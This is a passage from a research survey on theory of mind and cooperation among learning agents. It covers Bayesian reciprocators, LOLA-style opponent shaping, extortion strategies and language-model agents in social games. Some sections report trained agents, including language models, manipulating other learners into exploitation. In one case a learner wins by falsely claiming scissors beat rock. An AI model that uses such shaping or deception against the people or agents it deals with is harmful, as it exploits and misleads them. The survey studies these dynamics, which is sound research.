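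If Bob keeps first, the shared belief that he is a reciprocator falls to 0.09, so a reciprocator in Alice's place would also keep. If Alice then keeps, the products are 0.475, 0.2375 and 0.0125, and Bob's belief that she is a reciprocator rises to 0.66.

| What Bob sees | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Alice keeps, unprovoked | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
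| Alice keeps after Bob kept | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Alice gives, unprovoked | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Alice gives after Bob kept | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

This distinction lets two reciprocators recover from an accident. Suppose Alice's unprovoked "keep" was a slip. Bob refuses in return. Alice recognises his refusal as justified, so her belief in him rises to 0.66 and she gives. Her gift brings his belief in her back to exactly 0.5, and he gives too. If Alice could not tell a justified refusal from a selfish one, she would conclude that Bob was probably selfish and refuse again, and each further refusal would make both more suspicious.

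The timing of a mistake also matters. If Alice gives once before she slips, Bob's belief falls only from 0.66 to 0.5, which is still above one third, so he overlooks the slip. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this to first impressions, because the agent forgives late mistakes more easily than early ones.

### Does it survive among selfish players?

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent with simulated evolution. At each step, one randomly chosen player copies another, usually one with a high payoff, or occasionally switches to a random type. The first tests used populations of ten, made up of reciprocators, selfish players and altruists.

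These players never faced the same game twice, because a program generated a new set of options for every decision. Each option lowered the decision-maker's payoff, or occasionally left it unchanged, and raised another player's payoff by a larger amount. Players could always choose to do nothing. A fixed rule such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, cannot play these games because no option is labeled "cooperate".

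When pairs met repeatedly in private, selfish players won if a pair made only one or two decisions together. With three or more decisions, reciprocators were the most common type. With nine decisions per pair, reciprocators stayed ahead of selfish players until about 30% of actions were errors. Pairs needed longer to learn each other's type when there were more errors.

In a second test, no pair met twice, but other players could sometimes watch. Reciprocators won rather than selfish players only when observers were common. Observers could also identify altruists faster, because altruists keep giving to players whom everyone knows to be selfish. Reciprocators could tolerate action error rates above 20% if enough interactions were public, but selfish players took over once observers misperceived 7.5% of actions. Perception errors did more harm because, unlike action errors, they give players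 different evidence while the players still assume that they share it, which breaks the common-knowledge shortcut.

The third test was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in populations of 100 that included tit-for-tat, always-defect, extortion strategies and other standard rules. Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, always-defect won in most conditions, and the cooperative rules failed completely once errors exceeded 10%. Adding the Bayesian Reciprocator let cooperation survive at two to three times that error rate and at lower benefit-to-cost ratios. The same agent did best whether players moved simultaneously or in turn, although the leading standard rule differed between the two versions. Always-defect still won when games were very short or cooperation brought little benefit.

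Part of this advantage may come from memory. The standard rules react only to the last round, while the Bayesian Reciprocator accumulates evidence from the whole game. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the advantage comes from reasoning about motives.

### Whom the reciprocator leaves out

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their agent a parochial cooperator. It gives weight only to its own type, so it has no regard for a partner it recognises as an altruist. In the last row of the table, Alice gives even though Bob has just refused her. Bob's belief that she is a reciprocator falls to 0.09, and his best action from then on is to keep. If Alice really is an altruist, she will go on giving up 1 so that he gets 3, and she will get nothing back. The inference that protects reciprocators from selfish players also lets them exploit altruists.

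The agent also needs to know in advance which types exist, and in the simulations it always did. People seem to judge each other's motives by degree rather than by type. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), participants chose between two ways of dividing payoffs with another player and predicted other players' choices. A model in which people estimate graded weights, such as how much someone values another's payoff, outperformed more than 15,000 models based on discrete types in matching those predictions.

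Stanley and colleagues also found that most participants valued a stranger's payoff, but only about one ninth as much as their own. In the Give-Keep game, that weight makes the gift of 3 points worth a third of a point to the giver, less than the 1 point the giver gives up. Such a person would keep, leaving aside feelings about inequality, which the model measures separately. An agent that knew only three types would probably class them as selfish. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that future agents could discover new types for themselves.

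The generous prior also matters. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report that their results hold for other starting values, but in the Give-Keep game a reciprocator will not make the first gift if its initial belief that its partner is also a reciprocator is below one third. Its refusal suggests that it is probably not an altruist, but a selfish player would refuse too. If both players start at 0.3 and divide the rest equally between the other two types, nearly ruling out the altruist raises the partner's belief to about 0.45, and the partner gives. If they start below 0.2, the belief never reaches one third, and both keep refusing. Players can escape this in the randomly generated games because some gifts don't reduce the giver's payoff, so even a pessimistic reciprocator has a reason to make them.

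Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that no agent can fake the reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it. That holds for the rivals they tested, which did not plan ahead. A planner could cooperate while the stakes are low and defect when they are high. Agents that adapt to their partners can be vulnerable to such exploitation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), learners trained against an adaptive agent learned to extort it, although two extortioners pushed each other towards cooperation.

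### Copying a partner's strategy

A player can also infer how its partner behaves and copy that behavior, without inferring its motives. *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studies such a player. Its opponents follow fixed rules, each with one probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates and another after the other player defects. Bayesian tit-for-tat starts by treating all such rules as equally likely, updates its beliefs after each round, and adopts the rule it considers most likely for its opponent. It therefore needs no list of types, provided the opponent follows a rule of this kind.

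The game switches between a rich state, where cooperating gives the partner ten times what the cooperator gives up, and a poor state, where the multiple is two. Any defection in the rich state moves both players to the poor one. When only mutual cooperation could restore the rich state, a population of Bayesian tit-for-tat players resisted every opponent that returned cooperation in the rich state at most 40% of the time, including always-defect.

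Bayesian tit-for-tat did not resist invasion by always-cooperate. Two Bayesian tit-for-tat players begin by choosing at random and then copy each other's changing behaviour, so they never settle and sometimes defect. Unconditional cooperators avoid these losses when they play each other and can take over, but always-defect can then invade them. When Patra and colleagues excluded strategies that play tit-for-tat or always-cooperate in the rich state, Bayesian tit-for-tat raised cooperation and kept the game in the rich state for longer.

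Two Bayesian Reciprocators do not have this problem, because each has a fixed preference that the other can recognise. But the two studies used different games and rivals, so they do not show which strategy is better overall.

An agent that knows its partner's strategy must also decide how to respond. *Inferring to C or not to C* (2023), an earlier study of Bayesian players, found that players could beat a wider range of opponents by being slightly less generous than their partner appeared to be. Being more generous worked better when the benefits of mutual cooperation were large relative to its cost.

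### What inference adds and what concern adds

The Bayesian Reciprocator infers its partners' motives and is built to value some partners' payoffs. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) varies these two features separately in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Its agents predict the partner's next move, then weight the partner's payoff by a fixed λ and their own by 1 − λ.

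Mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. Suppose an agent looks one round ahead and expects its partner to cooperate with probability *q*. Cooperating costs the agent 1 + *q* on average and gains the partner 4 − *q*. It is the better choice when λ(4 − *q*) is greater than (1 − λ)(1 + *q*), which simplifies to:

λ > (1 + *q*)/5

An agent that is certain its partner will cooperate needs a λ above 0.4 to cooperate itself. At λ = 0 the condition fails for every *q*, so the agent defects no matter how well it predicts its partner.

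The simulations by Albarracin and colleagues gave the same result. Learning about a partner did not lead agents to cooperate if they had no concern for that partner, and it helped modestly when λ was already near the level needed for cooperation. Pairs with strong and similar concern cooperated reliably, but when only one partner cared, the other exploited it. Planning further ahead also made agents much more cooperative towards a partner that returned cooperation.

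In these experiments λ stays fixed, so a caring agent keeps caring about a partner that exploits it. The Bayesian Reciprocator instead withdraws its concern as evidence against a partner accumulates. Its concern gives it a reason to cooperate, and inference limits how much others can exploit it.

Two earlier systems point the same way. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, gave learning agents a penalty for disappointing a partner:

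guilt = sensitivity × (what the agent thinks its partner expected − what the partner got)

The guilt penalty is zero if the partner gets at least what it expected. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' Stag Hunts, two stag hunters get 40 each and two hare hunters get 20 each, while a lone hare hunter gets 30 and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. If the partner hunts hare and expected 30, an agent that hunts stag gets 0 but incurs no penalty, while one that hunts hare gets 20 minus 10 times its sensitivity to guilt. An agent with a sensitivity above 2 therefore prefers to hunt stag, and it would also do so if its partner hunted stag. Nguyen and colleagues set the sensitivity at 200, so when both hunt hare, the penalty outweighs the agent's reward of 20 once it estimates that its partner expected slightly more than 20.

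Theory of mind still increased cooperation. Agents with guilt cooperated less when they did not update their beliefs about the partner's expectations, especially when both agents started out unlikely to cooperate. In a small grid version where both agents started near the hares, ordinary learners learned to hunt hare. Agents with guilt learned to hunt the stag, and they learned faster with theory of mind. Agents with theory of mind but no guilt were much slower to cooperate in large groups. The inference was easier than in most settings because the agents found out after every episode whether each player had cooperated.

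When agents have no concern for others, inference can help either side of a conflict. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) rewarded agents for predicting what others believed. Two teammates had to stay near a target without revealing it to an adversary. When the teammates received this extra reward, their score rose from 2.21 to 2.76 and the adversary's fell from −15.17 to −17.78. When only the adversary received it, its score rose to −14.01 and the team's fell to 1.64. These are preliminary results from one simple environment, and the method requires access to the other agents' internal beliefs during training.

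### When reading people well leads to cooperation

Studies of people also suggest that better inference does not always lead to more cooperation. In *Theory-of-mind Ability and Cooperation*, Ridinger and McBride (2017) measured students' theory of mind with a test that shows 36 photographs of eyes and asks what each person is thinking or feeling. The students then played a Prisoner's Dilemma for money. Each player earned $6 if both cooperated and $3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned $8 and the other player earned $1.

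Among 112 students who chose simultaneously, test scores did not predict cooperation. Another 104 played a version in which the second player saw the first player's move before choosing. In this version, high scorers cooperated more often when moving first and returned cooperation more often when moving second. They also predicted others' cooperation more accurately in both situations. Once Ridinger and McBride accounted for these beliefs, the link between test scores and cooperation largely disappeared. High scorers cooperated more because they expected more cooperation, which suggests that they were not simply kinder.

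Whether inferring a partner's motives leads to cooperation depends on how many players reciprocate. Let *x* be the share of second movers who return cooperation, and suppose all second movers answer defection with defection. A first mover gets 1 + 5*x* on average by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so cooperating earns more only if *x* is above 0.4. Ridinger and McBride cite earlier studies in which between 30% and 50% of players reciprocated. A first mover who estimates *x* accurately would therefore cooperate in some of those groups and defect in others.

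Their third experiment varied the partner. Sixty-eight students moved first against partners represented by pairs of eyes from the test. Each partner's reply was the one that most of 77 other students expected from a person with those eyes. High scorers cooperated more with partners whose eyes most people trusted and less with those whose eyes most people distrusted. The financial benefit was small. Against partners whose eyes suggested they would defect, a score one standard deviation higher added about 7 cents to an expected payoff of $3.20.

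DeAngelo and McCannon (2017), in *Theory of Mind predicts cooperative behavior*, used the same kind of eye test and found that high scorers cooperated less in a Prisoner's Dilemma and earned more. They may have cooperated less because they correctly expected little reciprocity, or because they were more willing to exploit others.

Accurate beliefs about partners can destroy cooperation that mistaken beliefs would sustain. *Minds and cooperation* (Wu, 2025) modelled an evolving population of defectors and conditional cooperators, who return cooperation but not defection. Cooperation could last if first movers assumed that their partners would act as they themselves would, but it broke down if they used theory of mind to recognise that partners differ.

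Ridinger and McBride's payoffs illustrate how this can happen. Let *x* now be the share of conditional cooperators, and let everyone play once in each role. If first movers assume others are like themselves, conditional cooperators start by cooperating and defectors start by defecting. Over both roles, conditional cooperators average 4 + 8*x* and defectors 6 + 5*x*, so conditional cooperators do better once they exceed two thirds of the population.

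If first movers know the true shares instead, everyone, including defectors, cooperates when moving first as long as *x* is above 0.4. Both types then earn the same when they move first, but when they move second, defectors get 8 and conditional cooperators get 6. Defectors therefore spread until *x* falls to 0.4, and first movers stop cooperating.

In this example, players know how common each type is but nothing about their current partner, so a defector loses nothing by betraying that partner. Bayesian Reciprocators can hold a betrayal against the player who committed it only if they meet that player again or others saw it. When Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues removed both repeat meetings and observers, selfish players won.

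## What happens when agents anticipate each other's learning?

The Bayesian Reciprocator assumes that its partner's type never changes, so it only has to find out which type it faces. A learning agent, however, changes its strategy with experience, including its experience of how its partner treats it. Its partner can therefore choose actions partly to influence what it learns. This is called opponent shaping, where "opponent" means any other player, including one worth cooperating with.

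In Battle of the Sexes, agent A went to the opera alone so that B would come there later. A was trying to change one of B's beliefs, and this took three rounds. The methods below aim to change the partner's whole policy, often over hundreds of games.

### The LOLA update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known method, LOLA. Let θ₁ be the number that defines agent 1's policy and θ₂ the number that defines agent 2's. (A neural network has many such numbers, but one each is enough to explain the idea.) V₁ is the total discounted reward that agent 1 can expect when these two policies meet, and V₂ is the same for agent 2. A naive learner treats its partner's policy as fixed and takes a small step in the direction that raises its own value:

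change in θ₁ = δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁

Here ∂V₁/∂θ₁ is the rate at which V₁ rises as θ₁ increases, and δ sets the size of the step.

A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the value it will have after agent 2's next learning step, Δθ₂. If that step is small, this value is approximately:

V₁ + Δθ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂

LOLA assumes that agent 2 is a naive learner with step size η, so Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂. Substituting this and differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives the update:

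change in θ₁ = δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

The first term is the ordinary learning update. In the added term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy, and ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ measures how much agent 1 can alter agent 2's incentive to make that change. Differentiation also produces another term, because ∂V₁/∂θ₂ depends on θ₁, but Foerster and colleagues drop it to focus on agent 1's influence over the learning step.

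Take a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2. Agent 2 cooperates in a fraction *q* of rounds. Agent 1 cooperates with probability *r* after agent 2 has cooperated, and never after it has defected. Over a long game agent 1 cooperates in a fraction *rq* of rounds, so the average payoffs per round are:

V₁ = 2*q* − *rq*

V₂ = 2*rq* − *q*

A naive agent 1 lowers *r*, because returning cooperation only reduces its payoff (∂V₁/∂*r* = −*q*). But agent 2's incentive to cooperate is 2*r* − 1, which grows by 2 for each unit of *r*, and agent 1 gains 2 − *r* for each unit of *q*. LOLA's added term, leaving out δ, is therefore η × (2 − *r*) × 2. With *r* = 0.2, *q* = 0.5 and η = 0.25, this term is 0.9, which outweighs the −0.5 from ordinary learning, so the LOLA agent becomes more reciprocal.

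In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of naive learners mostly ended in mutual defection, while pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this surprised the researchers. The LOLA agents had no concern for each other's payoffs and did not try to infer each other's motives. They returned cooperation because doing so taught their partner to cooperate.

### What the early methods assumed

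LOLA's derivation assumes that the partner is a naive learner, so it is wrong whenever two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes them as "arrogant", because each acts as if it could shape the other without having to adapt in return. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) tested pairs of LOLA agents in a game of Chicken where a crash gives each player −100 and every other payoff lies between −1 and 1. The pairs averaged −85.96, since each agent kept driving straight as if the other would learn to swerve.

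LOLA also needs to know or estimate the partner's policy, and it looks only a step or so ahead. Lu and colleagues looked much further ahead by treating the partner's learning as a longer game, in which each move is the choice of a policy for a whole episode and the partner learns from the episode afterward. The shaping agent learns by trial and error which sequence of policies brings it the most reward over 100 episodes. It still sees the partner's current policy in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, but it doesn't need a model of how the partner learns. Its training assumes that the partner keeps updating while the shaping agent's own higher-level strategy stays fixed, which isn't true when two shaping agents train together. Lu and colleagues therefore started with naive partners and gradually replaced them with other shaping agents. Pairs of shaping agents trained this way learned to cooperate.

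Naive learners did badly against a shaping agent. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, the shaping agent averaged −0.51 and its naive partner −2.14. The partner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2.

### Extortion

A shaping agent can take most of the benefit of cooperation for itself. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can enforce a fixed, unequal relation between the two payoffs, whatever the other does. An extortion strategy ensures that:

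own payoff − mutual-defection payoff = χ × (partner's payoff − mutual-defection payoff)

The extortion factor χ is greater than 1. Agent 1 in the example above is an extortioner if *r* lies between one half and 1. Mutual defection pays 0 there, so χ is V₁/V₂, or (2 − *r*)/(2*r* − 1). If agent 2 gives in and always cooperates, the results are:

| Chance *r* that agent 1 returns cooperation | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff | χ |
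|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 7 |

Even in the last row, agent 2 earns more by cooperating than by defecting, so an agent that adapts towards higher reward will give in. Press and Dyson add that only a player with a theory of mind about its opponent can do better. Such a player can recognise that the extortioner also loses if cooperation stops, and can hold out for a larger share. They compare this to the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing.

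### How two extortioners come to cooperate

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, used the same payoffs as the example above to explain why selfish shaping can produce cooperation. Agents that could observe a naive partner learn over many games learned to extort it, even if they started out always defecting. When two agents with extortion strategies then trained against each other, both became cooperative.

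Suppose both agents return cooperation with probability *r* = 0.8 and never cooperate after a defection. Cooperation between them dies out, and over a long game both earn close to 0. But each agent is also a learner facing an extortioner, which makes extra cooperation worthwhile. One more cooperative move lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and brings back 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 on average in the next round. Both agents therefore raise *r*, which gives the other more reason to raise it further, toward *r* = 1, where both play tit-for-tat.

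Agents that always defect give each other no reason to change. Meulemans and colleagues found that groups made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, while groups that also contained naive learners reached cooperation. The learning-aware agents moved away from defection because they could profit by extorting the naive learners. When they played one another, they then shifted from extortion to cooperation.

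LOLA happens to combine both pressures. It simulates a naive learner that starts from the real partner's current policy. If LOLA simulates only a few learning steps, the simulated partner still resembles the real one, which is itself an extortioner, and the pair cooperates. When Meulemans and colleagues increased the number of simulated steps to 20, the simulated partner no longer resembled the real one. Each agent tried to extort the other, and both received little reward.

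Their own learning rule does not need access to the partner's policy. Real learners average over many games before each update, so a single action has only a tiny effect on what the partner learns. The rule accounts for this by adding up these effects. Neural networks trained this way extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, whereas the same networks trained with the rule of Lu and colleagues ended up defecting.

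### Cooperation without naive partners

These methods still depend on dividing agents into fast naive learners and slow shaping agents. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removes this division by letting each agent play both parts. Its agents are sequence models, networks that choose each move based on everything that has happened in the current game. Such a network can adapt to its partner during a game while its weights stay fixed, which is known as in-context learning. Training changes the weights between games, so an agent can learn quickly within a game and slowly across games.

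Each game was a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. Agents played half their games against other learning agents and half against fixed strategies. A fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Agents were not told which kind of partner they faced.

Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. One was a standard algorithm that treats other agents as part of the environment. The other trained the network to predict the moves and rewards in a game, then used it to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favour moves with better predicted results. The agents converged on cooperation with both methods, across 10 independent training runs with different random seeds.

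To find out why, Weis and colleagues ran the process in stages:

| Stage | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent plays only random fixed strategies | It learns to identify a strategy and switch to the best reply within a game |
| 2 | A new agent plays the frozen agent from stage 1 | It learns to extort that agent |
| 3 | Two extortioners from stage 2 play each other | They move towards cooperation, both within games and across them |
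| 4 | Agents play a mixture of learners and fixed strategies from the start | They learn to cooperate |

An agent needs to adapt to varied partners, but this ability also exposes it to extortion. In stage 2, the standard algorithm found an extortion strategy worth about 1.25 points per round, more than the 1 point for mutual cooperation, while the predictive method earned about 0.9. The results in stage 3 were less reliable. With the standard algorithm, two extortioners first moved towards cooperation but in some runs later fell back into defection.

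Weis and colleagues also trained agents only against another learner, without the fixed strategies, and these agents ended in mutual defection. Agents also ended there when they received a fixed partner's exact probabilities, or a signal that the partner was another learner. An agent with this information doesn't need to work out whom it faces during the game, so it has less reason to develop the adaptability that makes mutual extortion possible. The evidence that varied partners matter is slightly less clear for the predictive method, because removing them also changed the data used for the network's initial training.

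*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) also found that information about partners can hinder cooperation. It did so when agents could choose their partners and were told who each one was. The paper offers a different explanation, that a cooperator must learn how to treat many partners to avoid exploitation, while a defector gains as soon as it has learned to exploit one. Agents that form a hierarchy, by contrast, need to recognise one another.

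### Is this theory of mind?

LOLA does only part of what theory of mind requires. Its update models the partner's goal, through V₂, and how the partner pursues that goal, but not what the partner believes.

The sequence models are not built to represent goals or beliefs explicitly. Any information about a partner is spread across the network's internal state, and Weis and colleagues examined only behaviour. An agent that had merely learned that partners become more cooperative after it cooperates could act in the same way. Their test with identified partners is also evidence against crediting the agents with theory of mind, because agents with better information about their partners cooperated less. The agents cooperated because they responded to each other, which they may do without understanding each other. A stricter test, similar to the Sally-Anne test, would change what the partner has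 seen while keeping its past moves the same, and check whether the agent's predictions change.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the theory that inspired the predictive method, makes a much stronger claim about idealised agents that predict their own actions as well as the world. It argues that this lets them reason about others running similar algorithms and reach what it calls infinite-order theory of mind. The networks in the experiment are small approximations of these agents, so the theory does not establish that the networks have the same ability.

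### When one side learns better than the other

Two extortioners restrain each other because each can reward or punish the other's learning. A weaker learner has no such hold over its partner.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, ran the first test of shaping with language models. They used two copies of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, a very small model, and had each answer with a single symbol for its move. The ordinary learner updated after every 20-round episode, while the shaper updated only after five episodes and saw a running count of past outcomes. The average payoffs per round after training were:

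| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Ordinary learner facing a shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Stag Hunt both players gain, because joint hunting is also the shaper's best outcome. In Chicken the total payoff stays about the same, and the shaper gets the better outcome for itself every time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the total payoff doubles, but the ordinary learner loses nine tenths of its own. This is worse for the partner than extortion in Press and Dyson's sense, which leaves the partner at least as well off as mutual defection. The shaper first cooperated enough to keep its partner cooperating, then slowly withdrew its cooperation, and the partner did not learn fast enough to keep up. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's rewards so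 that it valued mutual cooperation most, the ordinary learner received 2.86.

A shaper can also treat equals and weaker learners differently. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce its own learning rule for small games, using only the agent's own experience. By the end of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a naive partner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the agent in 16.4%. When the agent instead used its final policy from the first match onward, the naive partner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the exploitation depended on how the agent's policy changed across matches. Two copies of the agent cooperated in 99.8% of their final rounds. But during training, copies that played each other both received the average of their two payoffs, so this cooperation did not arise from self-interest alone.

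Pressure between shapers does not always resolve well either. Lee and colleagues also tested their agent in a game of Chicken against two shaping methods that always drove straight. Their agent refused to yield and mostly crashed. An extortioner in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives its partner a reason to cooperate more, but two players in Chicken who both insist on driving straight keep crashing.

### Shaping that teaches reciprocity

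Exploitation is not inevitable. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which is cheap enough to use on language models. An action's advantage for a player, *A*, is how much better that player does after the action than it would on average. Ordinary training reinforces agent 1's actions in proportion to *A*₁, its own advantage. Advantage Alignment uses:

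*A*₁ + βγ × (discounted sum of agent 1's past advantages) × *A*₂

Here γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. The result is a form of reciprocity in which training reinforces actions that help agent 2 if the game has recently gone well for agent 1, and actions that hurt agent 2 if it has gone badly.

One of Piche and colleagues' three games, Trust-and-Split, involves free conversation. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. Both do best over time by telling the truth and letting the player who values the coins more have them all. Language models trained in the ordinary way told the truth about their hands but then demanded every coin, which gave them 27.5 points each per round. Models trained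 with Advantage Alignment averaged 41.6 each.

These models held up against greedy partners, earning 26.2 to the partners' 30.0, but took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1. The results were more encouraging when a new learner trained against a fixed model. The learner cooperated when the fixed model had been trained with Advantage Alignment. When it was instead GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, the learner found ways to exploit it, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock. A reciprocal agent can therefore protect itself and teach a simpler learner to cooperate without exploiting it.

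The method is not yet dependable. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a different model, Olmo 3, failed. The successful runs used Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the far more capable models that people now use as agents. Training also requires access to the other player's rewards, which competing companies are unlikely to share.

### Beyond two-by-two games

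Results from larger games are mixed. Meulemans and colleagues tested their learning-aware agents in a two-player version of Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, where players can also temporarily freeze each other. The agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning. But those partners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by earlier methods, because the river was cleaner and the players froze each other less. When two learning-aware agents played each other, they divided the cleaning more fairly.

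Lee and colleagues had less success in the Coin Game, in which two players on a small grid collect coins and can harm each other by taking coins of the wrong colour. The learning rule their network produced there was practically the same as ordinary learning and did no shaping.

Influencing other agents' learning is also harder in larger groups, because each agent supplies only a small part of what any other agent experiences. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), ten agents played a game in which each could give up some of its own reward to benefit another. Agents that judged one another by direct experience and gossip outperformed LOLA and another shaping method. Reputation lets a whole group respond to what an agent does, whereas a shaping agent has to influence each partner's learning itself.

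## Do language-model agents understand each other well enough to cooperate?

Most of the agents described so far learned or computed their behaviour for one game at a time. A language-model agent, whose decisions come from a large language model, starts with what the model learned from human writing, including many accounts of what people believe and want. Language models often answer well when asked what a partner is thinking, but to cooperate, an agent also has to act on the answer.

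### Predicting a partner and responding to it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to it. They measure the second by regret:

regret = reward from the best response to this partner − reward the agent received

Their simplest test was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Regret is the average number of points per round an agent falls short of always winning, so choosing at random gives a regret of 1. Llama-2 70B predicted its partner's next move correctly 96.8% of the time. Playing the best reply to its own predictions would have given it a regret of about 0.05, but its actual regret was 0.97. The newer Llama-3 70B still had a regret of 0.24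 when the prompt included the partner's actual next move. A simple program that learned the game from scratch had a regret of 0.08.

*Position* mainly covers open models from 2024 and earlier, and one model trained to reason step by step partly reversed the pattern. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a regret of only 0.07, although it predicted just 64% of its partner's moves. Against a partner that reacted to its moves, its regret rose to 0.91. A model can therefore be good at predicting its partner or at responding to it without being good at both. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still lists this "knowing-doing gap" among the problems with current tests.

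Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested 14 models on a game that requires both abilities at once. Two agents, each with a profession, try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. One word suits the first player's profession, one suits the second's, one loosely suits both, and one is a common word unrelated to either. The best choice depends on who knows what:

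| What the players know | Word both should choose |
|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | The word that suits both |
| Only player 1 knows the other's profession | Player 2's word |
| Neither knows the other's profession | The unrelated word |

Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time in the first two situations. In the second, most other models made the right choice together in only 20 to 30% of games. The third was the hardest for every model, usually because an agent chose the word that suited its own profession, which its partner could not know. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled there unless the prompt told it to consider what its partner knew.

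### Giving an agent a model of its partner

A prompt of this kind is the simplest way to supply theory of mind. A program can produce nested reasoning by asking the model what the partner will do, then what the partner expects the agent to do, and so on, including each answer in the next question. In the word game, prompts that required reasoning made accidental matches rarer, but only the most capable models coordinated better as a result. Weaker models often contradicted the prompt's description of who knew what.

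Another way is to test guesses about the partner against its behaviour. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, had GPT-4 write hypotheses about a partner's strategy, such as "always defect", and predict its next move from each one. Every hypothesis has a value, which changes after each prediction:

new value = old value + 0.3 × (result − old value)

The result is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The agent relies on a hypothesis once its value reaches 0.7. Starting from zero, this takes four correct predictions in a row, which raise the value to 0.76. One wrong prediction then lowers it to 0.23, and the agent starts considering other hypotheses again.

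Across 30 scenarios in four games, this agent usually did better than other language-model agents. When partners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma started by defecting, it defected too, then cooperated once they began to return cooperation. A reinforcement-learning method called OPRE still earned more in that game overall. Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE collected resources more efficiently, while GPT-4 often walked across the map for something it could have picked up nearby.

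A written hypothesis commits the agent to one account of its partner. To keep several possibilities open, *TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to represent its partner in ten vectors, which are lists of numbers in the model's internal format. During training, two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, play together. As the partner writes out its reasoning, the training program extracts ten of its internal states. The agent learns to produce vectors close to these from its own observations alone. The training never rewards success at the task. When the agent later plays, it generates the ten vectors first and then reasons in words.

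In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, this raised the average score from 94.7 to 106.7. An agent that received its partner's actual intention and next action scored 117.7, so the vectors provided about half of that gain. The method also raised scores by an average of 17 points with GPT-5.4, a much stronger partner it had not trained with. In six-party negotiations, the share that ended in a deal rose from 62% to 71%, but with only 100 negotiations this could be chance (p = 0.078).

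Better partner models also helped agents when they played as opponents. In Decrypto, a word game, a team passes coded clues while an eavesdropper tries to break the code. The training raised the win rate from 10.4% to 14.8% when the trained agent decoded for the team, and from 87.4% to 93.5% when it was the eavesdropper.

### When depths of reasoning do not fit

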